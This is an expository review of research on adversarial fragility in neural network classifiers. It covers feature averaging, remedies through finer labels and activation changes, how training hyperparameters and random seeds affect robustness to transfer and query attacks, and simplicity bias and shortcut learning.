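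Min and Vidal traced the process step by step for networks whose parameters start very small. At first the neurons stay small and mainly change direction. A neuron that counts towards the positive class turns towards a weighted sum of the positive centres that activate it, and away from the negative ones. The weight on centre k is proportional to

cos(μₖ, w)^(p−1),

where the cosine measures how closely the neuron's pattern w already points towards that centre. In an ordinary ReLU network p = 1, so every active centre pulls equally hard and the neuron tends towards their average. With p = 3, a centre that is twice as well aligned pulls four times as hard, so a small early lead grows until the neuron points at one centre. Later the neurons keep their directions and grow, and the loss falls.

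### Proofs, a conjecture and their assumptions

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) gave the first proof that training leads to fragile networks, in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They assumed that the training examples were nearly at right angles to each other, which requires fewer examples than input dimensions. They also proved fragility only at the training examples. Frei and colleagues removed both limits by requiring only the cluster centres to be nearly at right angles.

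Frei and colleagues studied data grouped into k clusters in d dimensions, with cluster centres of length √d. In this setting, a training set of at least k·ln²(d) examples is enough for good accuracy on new inputs. They proved that a network exists whose labels stay the same when an input moves by any distance up to √d/8, but that gradient flow leads to a network that a change of order √(d/k) can fool. Both the accuracy and the fragility hold for any starting point and any number of neurons, provided the training loss becomes small enough, so using a larger network does not remove the fragility.

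The step that fools the network depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so apart from its sign, it is the same for every input and for every network that gradient flow might reach. An attacker who can collect similar labelled data could estimate it from the class averages without querying the model. This matches earlier findings in real networks that one perturbation can change the predicted labels of many inputs and that an attack built for one model often works on another.

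Frei and colleagues did not show what the trained network looks like. Min and Vidal conjectured that, with small enough initial weights and enough neurons, data and training time, an ordinary ReLU network approaches the averaging classifier F, while one with p of at least 3 (but not too large) approaches G. They proved part of the mechanism, for the early phase of training and for data without noise. They also trained networks of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched both halves of the conjecture.

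Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, then proved the ReLU half for ordinary gradient descent, with finite steps and a finite training time. To simplify the network, they fixed its output weights and trained only the hidden layer. In their proof, every positive neuron responds to every positive training example after the first update. From then on, all the examples contribute almost equally, so the neurons end up near the average. On the half about larger p, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, report that Min and Vidal have since proved that gradient flow finds robust solutions with the modified activation.

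All of these proofs concern networks with one hidden layer, and they require the data to have many dimensions relative to the number of clusters. With very little noise, the inequality that Frei and colleagues assume allows about nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. If the noise vectors are as long as the cluster centres, even two clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions. Li and colleagues require the dimension to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, though they say their conditions may not be the tightest possible.

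Their simulations suggest that averaging is much more common than the proofs guarantee. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, averaging appeared with 1,000 training examples and persisted with 10,000 and 50,000, so more data of the same kind did not remove it. It also persisted when the centres had unequal lengths or were not quite at right angles, but it depended on a small learning rate and small starting values. This dependence doesn't contradict Frei and colleagues' result, which covers any starting point, because a network can be fragile without being an exact average.

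### Finer labels

If a network is fragile because training doesn't require it to separate clusters with the same label, one fix is to give each cluster its own label. Li and colleagues proved that when a network is trained to predict the cluster, and its predictions are then merged into the two original classes, each neuron learns one cluster centre. The resulting classifier withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

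Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed another network that classifies every cluster correctly, with almost no loss, but is still as fragile as the averaging classifier. Gradient descent does not produce this network when training on the finer labels. Its implicit bias leads to a robust network with k labels, even though the same bias leads to a fragile one with two.

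To test the idea on images, they merged MNIST's ten classes into odd and even digits, and CIFAR-10's ten into the first five classes and the other five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two merged labels and another on the original ten. To compare the networks fairly, they added up the second network's five scores for each merged label and took the difference between the two sums. They then attacked both networks with perturbations of increasing size.

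The network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both collections, whether the limit was on the total length of the change or on the change to any one pixel. Li and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Sanyal and colleagues had found a similar benefit from finer classes in experiments on photographs.

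The robustness gain alone does not show that averaging was the cause, because ten labels also carry more information than two. Li and colleagues tested for averaging more directly by examining neurons inside the networks. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer network of 30 hidden neurons, and used the average internal response to each class as that class's "centre". After training on two labels, each covering five classes, the neurons for each label matched all five of its class centres about equally. After training on ten labels, each group of neurons mainly matched one centre. This is good evidence that averaging occurs in the last layers of a real image classifier, although the earlier layers had already learned to separate the ten classes.

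The researchers also compared finer labels with adversarial training on simulated data with ten clusters. Half the distance between two cluster centres was about 39, and adversarial training worked best with perturbations of length 40. It pushed the neurons towards separate centres, but less completely than finer labels did, and the resulting network was slightly less robust.

The obvious drawback is that someone has to identify and label the clusters, since few datasets come with a list of them. In slides for a 2025 conference, Li and colleagues suggest that models that handle both images and text could now supply these labels on a large scale.

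### A different activation function

Min and Vidal's repair needs no new labels. They replace the output of each neuron with

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

which for p = 1 is the ordinary ReLU. Dividing by the length of w keeps the output from growing too fast as the weights grow. If p is too large, however, almost every neuron outputs nearly zero and training stalls.

They tested it on the odd-or-even task with networks of 500 hidden neurons. Robust accuracy rose with p, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than with ReLU. In another test, they grouped the 256 object classes of Caltech256, a photograph collection, into ten arbitrary larger classes and trained on features from an existing ResNet-152. Larger values of p again improved accuracy and robustness.

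On MNIST, the neurons did not learn individual digits, contrary to what the theory would suggest. The hidden layer did keep more distinct patterns than an ordinary ReLU layer, and Min and Vidal suspect this is the reason for the gain. The method also helped when the task was to name the digit, even though that task was not designed to contain the hidden clusters that motivate the method. The experiments used only shallow networks, sometimes on top of a fixed deep one, so they don't show how well the activation would work throughout a large model.

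### When the robust solution takes too long to reach

Even where the implicit bias points to a robust classifier, training may approach it very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this in March 2026 for about the smallest example possible. There are two training points on a line, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at +1, and the network has two neurons:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

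The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Both gradient flow and gradient descent converge to it once they classify the two points correctly. After enough steps, the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting values. The denominator keeps growing, but only like the logarithm of the number of steps t, because the loss and its gradient shrink as the outputs grow. The boundary's distance from 0 therefore falls like 1/ln(t), so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Halving the distance reached after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total, and halving it again takes about a trillion.

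In simulations with several common ways of choosing the starting values, convergence was at least this slow. How much robustness is lost depends on the constant in the numerator. A network that happens to start nearly balanced has its boundary close to 0 from early on, so it has little room to improve, while the boundary of an unbalanced network may never get that close in practice. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, but did not prove, that larger networks are unlikely to avoid the problem, since the same slow dynamics can arise in part of a larger network.

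Faster methods exist for linear classifiers. One takes larger steps as the loss shrinks, and its error falls like 1/t. It is unclear whether such methods would have the same implicit bias in a network with a hidden layer, and their large steps could overshoot or permanently switch off some neurons.

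## How training hyperparameters change resistance to attack

The gradient step in the previous section had one setting, the learning rate, but real training runs have several more hyperparameters. Engineers usually choose them by trying different values and keeping those that give the best accuracy on held-out data. These settings can also change a classifier's robust accuracy by tens of percentage points, while its ordinary accuracy changes much less.

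### Four settings in one update rule

Image classifiers often learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of training examples. With two common additions, momentum and weight decay, step t is

g_t = (1/B) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ_t) + λθ_t

v_t = μv_{t−1} + g_t

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηv_t,

where Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th example in the batch, B is the batch size, λ the weight decay, μ the momentum and η the learning rate. Typical values for a CIFAR-10 network are η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005, μ = 0.9 and B = 128.

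The learning rate scales every step, and a larger batch makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero, by one part in 20,000 per step at these values without momentum. Momentum carries over part of the previous step. If the gradient g stays the same for long enough, the velocity v grows to g/(1 − μ), where μ is the momentum. Steps then become ten times as long with a momentum of 0.9, and a hundred times as long with 0.99, as they would be without momentum.

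The learning rate η and batch size B affect which minima of the loss training can settle in. Suppose that near a minimum the loss is ½sθ², where θ is a single parameter and s is the sharpness. A plain gradient step changes θ to (1 − ηs)θ. If s is greater than 2/η, each step ends further from the minimum than it started. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore allows only minima with sharpness below 20, while a rate of 0.001 allows anything below 2,000. In real networks this relation is only approximate. Sharpness also tends to fall as η/B rises, so a smaller batch has an effect similar to a higher learning rate.

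Sharpness describes how the loss responds to changes in the parameters, but an attacker changes the input. The first layer multiplies parameters by inputs, so a network that tolerates small changes in one tends to tolerate small changes in the other. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measured smoothness by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. σ gives the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves, so a smoother loss has a smaller σ. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, σ rose as they lowered the learning rate.

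### Why smoothness helps against one attack and hurts against another

A black-box attacker has two main options. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits many altered versions of an input to the target and uses the outputs to find a change that causes a misclassification. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, uses full access to its parameters to find adversarial examples, and submits those to the target.

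Smoothness helps against queries because it forces the attacker to make larger changes. Let c be the rise in loss that flips the label and ‖g‖ the length of the gradient. If the loss curves upward most steeply along the gradient, the input must move a distance r that satisfies

‖g‖r + ½σr² = c.

With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, the distance is 1 when σ = 0 and 0.5 when σ = 4. A less smooth model therefore has adversarial examples closer to the original input, and the attacker is more likely to find one before running out of queries.

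The success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's. A step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about ε‖g‖cos α, where g is the target's gradient and α is the angle between the two gradients, so the step does almost nothing when they are at right angles. Zimmer and Karame compared a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with targets trained at other rates. The median cosine was about 0.25 for targets trained at high rates and fell to nearly 0 at the lowest.

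This measurement supports their explanation better than their formal argument does. They start from an upper bound on the probability that an adversarial example transfers. Making the target less smooth raises that bound if nothing else changes, so the bound falls only if the gradients also become dissimilar enough to compensate. They observed that the gradients became less similar, but the bound doesn't imply that this must happen.

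### What changing the learning rate did

Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data), gradually lowering the learning rate from its starting value. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept the other three at the typical values above, and averaged three runs for each setting. They tested both single networks and ensembles of three, five or seven networks whose outputs they averaged. In some ensembles, every network trained on all the data. In others, each network trained on a separate share, which was either random or had an uneven mix of classes.

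Both attacks used 1,000 test images and could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The transfer attack, Common Weakness, used ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query-based attack, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It was limited to 500 queries per image. The table gives ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy against each attack, in percent, for a single network and for three networks trained on separate random thirds of the data.

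| Learning rate | Single: ordinary | Single: transfer | Single: query | Three: ordinary | Three: transfer | Three: query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 | 75 | 62 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 | 90 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 | 92 | 2 | 44 |

The paper's headline result is that lowering the learning rate improves robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improves robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. These are percentage-point differences between extreme settings for the three-network ensemble, whose robust accuracy rose from 2% to 66% against transfer attacks and from 20% to 48% against query-based attacks. For a single network, the largest gains across all the rates tested were 49 and 16 points, respectively.

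The other hyperparameters had less consistent effects. Cutting weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000004 raised a single network's robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 0% to 41%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 points. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks to 27%. Momentum made almost no difference to networks trained on all the data, although lowering it helped ensembles trained on separate shares of the data. Momentum and batch size had weak or irregular effects on the full-data networks' resistance to query attacks.

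The trade-off was much worse on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks by only 9 points, from 11% to 20%, while ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy against query attacks both fell by 22 points.

The protection against transfer may also depend on the attacker's choices. All the surrogates used default settings, so they differed from a target trained at a very low learning rate. An attacker who knew that rate could train surrogates at the same rate, and their gradients might be closer to the target's.

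### Searching for a compromise

Resisting each of the two attacks works best with opposite settings, so Zimmer and Karame also searched all four hyperparameters together. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best settings found so far, and tried 100 configurations for each type of model. They looked for settings that gave both high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy against whichever attack did more damage. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of an adversarially trained model.

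| Model | Ordinary | Transfer | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, average over the earlier settings | 92 | 8 | 28 |
| Single network, tuned | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Seven networks on all the data, tuned | 90 | 47 | 46 |
| Five networks on separate random shares, tuned | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Adversarially trained model | 86 | 69 | 68 |

For a single network, tuning greatly improved resistance to transfer attacks but barely changed resistance to query attacks. Ensembles came closer to balancing the two. Adversarial training still did better against both attacks, by about 21 points on average, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was at most 4 points lower than the tuned models'. However, it took up to 40 hours of GPU time per model. The tuned models needed 41 epochs on average, compared with 186 at the default settings, not counting the search for the tuned settings.

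The search chose very different settings for the single network and for the five networks trained on separate shares of the data. For the single network, it kept a high learning rate of 0.13 but raised the batch size to 1,024 and cut weight decay to about a twenty-fourth of its default. This made the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, about a sixth of the default, which fits the account of sharpness above. For the five networks, it chose a learning rate of 0.0017 and a batch size of 32. Advice to raise or lower the learning rate is therefore incomplete without values for the other three hyperparameters.

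### Optimizers, schedulers and architectures

Zimmer and Karame left out the choice of optimizer, architecture and scheduler (the rule that changes the learning rate during training), citing their earlier finding that these have little effect on robustness. In that earlier paper, *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) trained ensembles of three, five or seven networks, training each network on its own share of the data. They searched for a learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately for each network. In some ensembles, the networks also had different, randomly chosen optimizers, schedulers or architectures.

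A regression on the CIFAR-10 results estimated how much each kind of variety changed robust accuracy. Mixing optimizers changed it by −0.1 points, mixing architectures by +0.8 and mixing schedulers by −0.9, none of them statistically significant. Tuning the other hyperparameters separately appeared to add 34.5 points. It produced no significant gain on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, but robust accuracy there was already around 94%.

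These results concern variety within an ensemble, so they don't show that a single network is equally robust whichever optimizer or architecture engineers choose. The 34.5-point gain is also hard to interpret, because the separately tuned networks trained on separate shares of the data, while each network in the baseline ensembles trained on all of it. In Zimmer and Karame's later results, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other settings at their defaults, seven networks each trained on all the data had a robust accuracy of 0% against transfer attacks, while seven trained on separate random shares reached 63%. Splitting the data could therefore account for much or all of the gain that the regression assigned to tuning.

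According to both papers, learning rate, momentum and weight decay deserve attention in ensembles facing transfer attacks. Andreina and colleagues did not test query-based attacks, so their results can't confirm or contradict the later paper's finding on those attacks. Optimizer choice can also influence which shortcuts a network learns, as the next section discusses.

### When only the random seed differs

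Even with every hyperparameter fixed, training still depends on a number called the random seed, which determines the initial parameter values, the order of the examples, and other random choices. Networks that differ only in their seed usually reach almost the same held-out accuracy, so engineers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with equally good held-out performance. They showed that these classifiers can behave very differently on other data. This problem is separate from training data that reward the wrong rule, which should give every well-trained classifier roughly the same fault. When training is underspecified, arbitrary choices determine which classifier it returns,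 so it may return a poor one even when a classifier that would do well in use fits the training data just as well.

D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests, which check a classifier on inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on ordinary validation images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's ordinary accuracy did not usefully predict its accuracy on the altered images. A larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, was much more accurate on pixelated images, but its accuracy still varied more on these than on ordinary images.

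They also analysed a simple network with random, fixed hidden weights, in which only the output layer is trained. A small shift to every input, chosen using one network's hidden weights, roughly tripled that network's error but barely affected networks with other random weights. In contrast, all the networks trained on the previous section's clustered data had the same weak direction. This difference matters to an attacker because a weakness specific to one seed is hard to find using a surrogate.

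Researchers have found that the random seed used in training can greatly affect a network's robustness. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy. They then used a program to try to prove that no allowed change to an image could alter the label a network gave it. At one perturbation size, the program succeeded for an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. When networks were trained to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviations were up to 11.8 points for proven robustness and 0.198 points for accuracy.

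Le and Cao tested only 100 images per network, and their program stopped after five minutes, so a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists. Still, the largest gain they found in a survey of 11 papers on proven robustness was 9.85 points, and none of those papers reported confidence intervals. Picking the best seed is also unreliable. Networks that did well on one half of the MNIST images also did well on the other half, but this relationship was weak on the Mars images.

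Variation between seeds also affects how much the learning-rate results can be trusted. Three runs per setting are enough to make the steady rise of tens of points in the transfer results convincing, but some of the smaller differences under query-based attacks could be due to chance.

The problem persists in recent, much larger models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a two-billion-parameter speech recognizer using six seeds. The recognizer outputs text, so it is not strictly a classifier, but the pattern is the same. The share of words it got wrong varied across seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. The seed that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on the other collection.

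All six runs began from identical parameters, so the initial values could not have caused the variation in error rates between groups of speakers. Most of that variation remained after Ginjala and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. This suggests that the order of the training examples was responsible, although they did not rule out small differences in how the hardware added numbers. Larger and more varied training sets reduced the effect of the random seed but did not eliminate it.

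Seed effects also make it harder to tell whether one design is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, in medical imaging, such claims need more evidence once this variation is taken into account.

### Tuning for the wrong target

Hyperparameters tuned on held-out data from the training source may not suit the data a classifier receives in use. In Zimmer and Karame's experiment, a single network had its best ordinary accuracy at learning rates of 0.08 and 0.1, but at those rates its robust accuracy against transfer attacks was 0%. Tuned settings can also perform poorly when the data change without an attacker.

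In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) retrained several published detectors of deepfakes (images made or altered with AI) on images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Where possible, they kept the hyperparameters that each detector's designers had recommended. One detector was a single trained layer on top of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, and its designers had tested it only on laboratory-made fakes. After retraining, it labelled every image as fake, so its 63% accuracy was simply the share of images that were fake.

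In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) returned to this approach and reached 81% on the same collection, 18 points higher and close to the best commercial detector's 82%. They chose their settings using 116 images held back from the new training data. For one pretrained network, lowering the starting learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised accuracy on those images from 64.1% to 84.6%. A 20-point difference is unlikely to be chance even with so few images, though a difference of three or four points easily could be.

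The 18 points reflect more than hyperparameters, because Castaneda and colleagues also tried different pretrained networks and retrained all their layers instead of only the last one. But the learning-rate comparison shows that a poor hyperparameter value could have hidden most of what the approach could do. To find a better value, they needed labelled examples from the environment where the detector would be used, which engineers often lack when they first train a classifier.

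## Why networks prefer simple cues that fail elsewhere

The random seed or learning rate can determine which of several equally accurate classifiers training produces, but some biases appear under almost any settings. One is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest cue that fits the data. This bias is harmful when that cue is a shortcut, meaning one that fails in the cases that matter.

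The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of photographs to be classified as waterbirds or landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land, so the background usually predicts the label. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained ordinary networks on these photographs. The networks labelled 88.8% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 32.2% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which is worse than guessing. An attacker who knows about such a shortcut can often cause an error by replacing the background, without having to compute a fine perturbation.

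Medical classifiers have had the same fault. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital's X-rays, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Some researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people nearby.

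### One easy cue and one hard one

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made images with two cues, each sufficient to determine the label. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. In one class the digit was a 0 and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit was a 1 and the photograph showed a truck. Several standard convolutional networks labelled new images of this kind almost perfectly. They had learned to tell 0 from 1 and had ignored the vehicles, so their accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers shuffled the digits between images but barely changed when they shuffled the photographs.

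Simpler artificial data gave the same result. One coordinate of each point separated the classes with a single threshold, while others needed several thresholds. Networks used the single-threshold coordinate even when it was less reliable than the others, which lowered their accuracy on ordinary test data. This preference also made the networks fragile, because an attacker could fool them by changing only that coordinate, and the same small change worked on many inputs. Fooling a classifier that combined all the coordinates would have required changing several of them. Ensembles and adversarial training often did not help.

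The digit and vehicle images do not show that the networks relied on the wrong cue, because nothing in the data indicated that the vehicle was the one that mattered. In Waterbirds, however, some training photographs include waterbirds on land, which shows that the background is unreliable. The question is why training makes so little use of these photographs.

### Why learning slows after the first cue

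The logistic loss scales each example's gradient by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the network's output, counted as positive if the predicted label is right. This factor is 0.5 when m is 0, about 0.05 when m is 3, and below 0.01 when m is 5. Once the network can recognize water, m is large for most of the photographs, so they have little effect on the rest of the network, including the parts that might have learned the shape of a beak. The exceptions still have a strong effect, but there are few of them, and Li, Kumar and Pathak point to earlier findings that a large network tends to memorize them one by one instead of learning the better cue.

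It might seem that the better cue must win in the end if it predicts every training label and the shortcut does not. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*, argued that it need not, because of gradient descent's implicit bias towards the shortest weight vector that gives every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose that each input to a linear classifier contains

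- a stable feature, +1 or −1, that always matches the label
- a shortcut, +3 or −3, that matches it in 990 of 1,000 examples
- 3,000 random numbers, each +1 or −1.

A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1, so its squared length is 1. A weight of 1/3 on the shortcut gives the right output for 990 examples, with a squared length of 1/9. The other 10 get an output of −1 and need a correction of 2 to reach 1. Small weights on an example's own random numbers can supply this correction, which adds 4/3,000 to the squared length for each example. The total is about 0.12. Chance overlaps between the random numbers raise it somewhat, but it stays well below 1, so the shortest solution relies on the shortcut, memorizes the exceptions, and mislabels almost every new exception.

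The model relies on the shortcut in this problem because the shortcut feature has large values, so a small weight on it is enough. Puli and colleagues proposed loss functions that discourage very large outputs and so push the outputs for all examples towards similar values. They proved that this bias makes the model rely on the stable feature in their linear problem, and reported less reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

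### A proof for a network with a hidden layer

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) follows a two-layer ReLU network through the whole course of training. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two numbers differ and negative if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

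The third number has a large advantage at the start because it correlates with the label by itself, and the first gradient steps move its weights in a useful direction. The first number alone can't be used to predict the label, and it helps only a neuron that already has a suitable weight on the second. Both features then grow exponentially, but the initial gradient on the XOR feature is smaller by a factor of about √d, so the shortcut soon determines nearly all the predictions. As the outputs grow, the gradient from the majority of examples shrinks, and the XOR feature almost stops growing.

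At the end of the period the proof covers, the network labels almost all examples correctly where the shortcut holds and almost none where it fails. Yet an earlier proof showed that the same kind of network learns XOR from a similar number of examples when the third number is uninformative. The shortcut therefore suppresses a feature that training would otherwise have found.

The proof requires q to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows, so it covers only shortcuts that almost never fail. In simulations with 100 numbers per input and a larger q, several neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500. After that, some neurons computed XOR and the rest still followed the shortcut.

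LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealized version with a single neuron and a fixed q. The shortcut stops growing when the pull of the exceptions balances that of the majority, at an output of ln((1 − q)/q). By then, the pull towards the XOR feature has fallen from 1/2 to 2q(1 − q). The table applies their formulas to four values of q, and its last column assumes that the XOR weight starts at 0.001.

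| Share of exceptions | Output where the shortcut stops growing | Pull left for XOR, relative to the start | Time until XOR overtakes, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 36% | 1 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 19% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 4% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.4% | 31 |

If the simple cue fails on one training example in ten, the better feature takes over after a modest delay. But if it fails on only one in a thousand, an engineer who stops training when held-out accuracy levels off would probably stop long before that happens.

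### When more data helps, and when it hurts

A different account leaves out the steps of training and treats learning as compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, suppose that a network behaves as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description has two parts, the rule and the corrections that the rule still needs. For N examples its length is

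L + N·b,

where L is the number of bits that describe the rule and b is the average number of bits per label for the corrections. A simple rule has a small L, which matters most when N is small. A more accurate rule has a smaller b, which matters more as N grows. The preferred rule changes at

N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (b_simple − b_complex).

Suppose that recognizing the background takes 100 bits and recognizing the bird takes 2,000, and that the bird always gives the right label. If the background gives the right label 75% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.81 bits per label, and the learner switches from the background to the bird at about 2,300 examples. If the background is right 95% of the time, the learner switches at about 6,600 examples, and at 99% it switches at about 23,500. If the background is always right in the training data, the learner never switches, however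 many examples it sees. Adding photographs in which the background gives the wrong label should therefore help much more than adding typical ones, which agrees with the XOR results.

More data can make a classifier less reliable. Suppose a bird's shape gives the right label 85% of the time, while an intricate detail of the photograph, combined with other cues, always gives the right label, but only for cameras in the training set. The detail takes many bits to describe, so a network trained on a moderate amount of data uses the shape. With enough data, the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity, and the network switches to the detail, which will fail on a new camera. In this case, simplicity bias can make a network trained on less data more robust.

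Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In the first test, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour did 75% of the time. Small networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In the second test, the researchers flipped the label for 15% of the digits and added a column of pixels with one of 100 random patterns. A network that memorized the patterns could work out what each colour meant and recover every label. As the training set grew, the networks relied more on shape at first, then less as they learned the patterns.

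Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change. The researchers measured L by training networks on each cue separately and counting how many examples they needed. The theory can therefore predict which cue networks will prefer once the difficulty of learning each is known, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier for them to learn than shape. Since engineers rarely know which unreliable cues a training set contains, they can't easily tell when to stop collecting data.

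### Optimizers with and without the bias

If simplicity bias causes shortcuts, an optimizer without that bias might avoid them. One way to test this is with Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024 and since used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. The gradient for a layer's weight matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each with its own strength. SGD changes the weights in proportion to those strengths, while Muon sets all the strengths to about 1, so weak patterns change the weights as much as strong ones.

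*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon. In a network without activation functions, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one after another, each in a time proportional to 1/s, where s is the pattern's strength in the data. A simplified Muon learns them all at once, finishing each in a time proportional to √s. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker pattern as the stronger one, while the simplified Muon takes half as long.

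The researchers then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with an added pixel whose position gave the class, much like the cue Jacobsen and colleagues used. They tested it on images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit. At the standard pixel brightness, the SGD-trained network mostly followed the digit, while the Muon-trained one mostly followed the pixel. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, the Muon-trained network came to do better than the SGD-trained one. SGD favours whichever cue is stronger, which helps only if that cue is the digit. The researchers compared brightness levels using each optimizer's best point during training, and finding that point in practice would require test images without the shortcut.

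In another experiment, transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The SGD-trained model then handled steps of −2, which it had never seen, nearly as well as steps of 2, but the Muon-trained model did not. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the loss to cross-entropy or added layers that practical transformers normally have. The experiment shows that learning one thing at a time can help a network find a common rule, but it gives little reason to expect the same difference in large models.

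### A trade-off in CLIP

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP models. In the versions built on ResNets, they replaced each ReLU with a smoother function. This made the networks less sensitive to fine detail relative to coarse patterns, which was their measure of simplicity. They fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer image sets with the same ten classes. They also attacked the networks with PGD, which repeatedly follows the gradient to raise the loss while limiting the change to each pixel, and with Pixle, which rearranges pixels using only the network's scores. The table gives accuracy in percent for the ResNet-50 version.

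| Activation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Under PGD | Under Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 96.0 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 41.2 | 15.6 |
| Slightly smoother | 96.2 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 40.7 | 17.8 |
| Smoother | 96.4 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 28.1 | 12.8 |
| Smoothest of the four | 96.7 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 26.6 | 3.6 |

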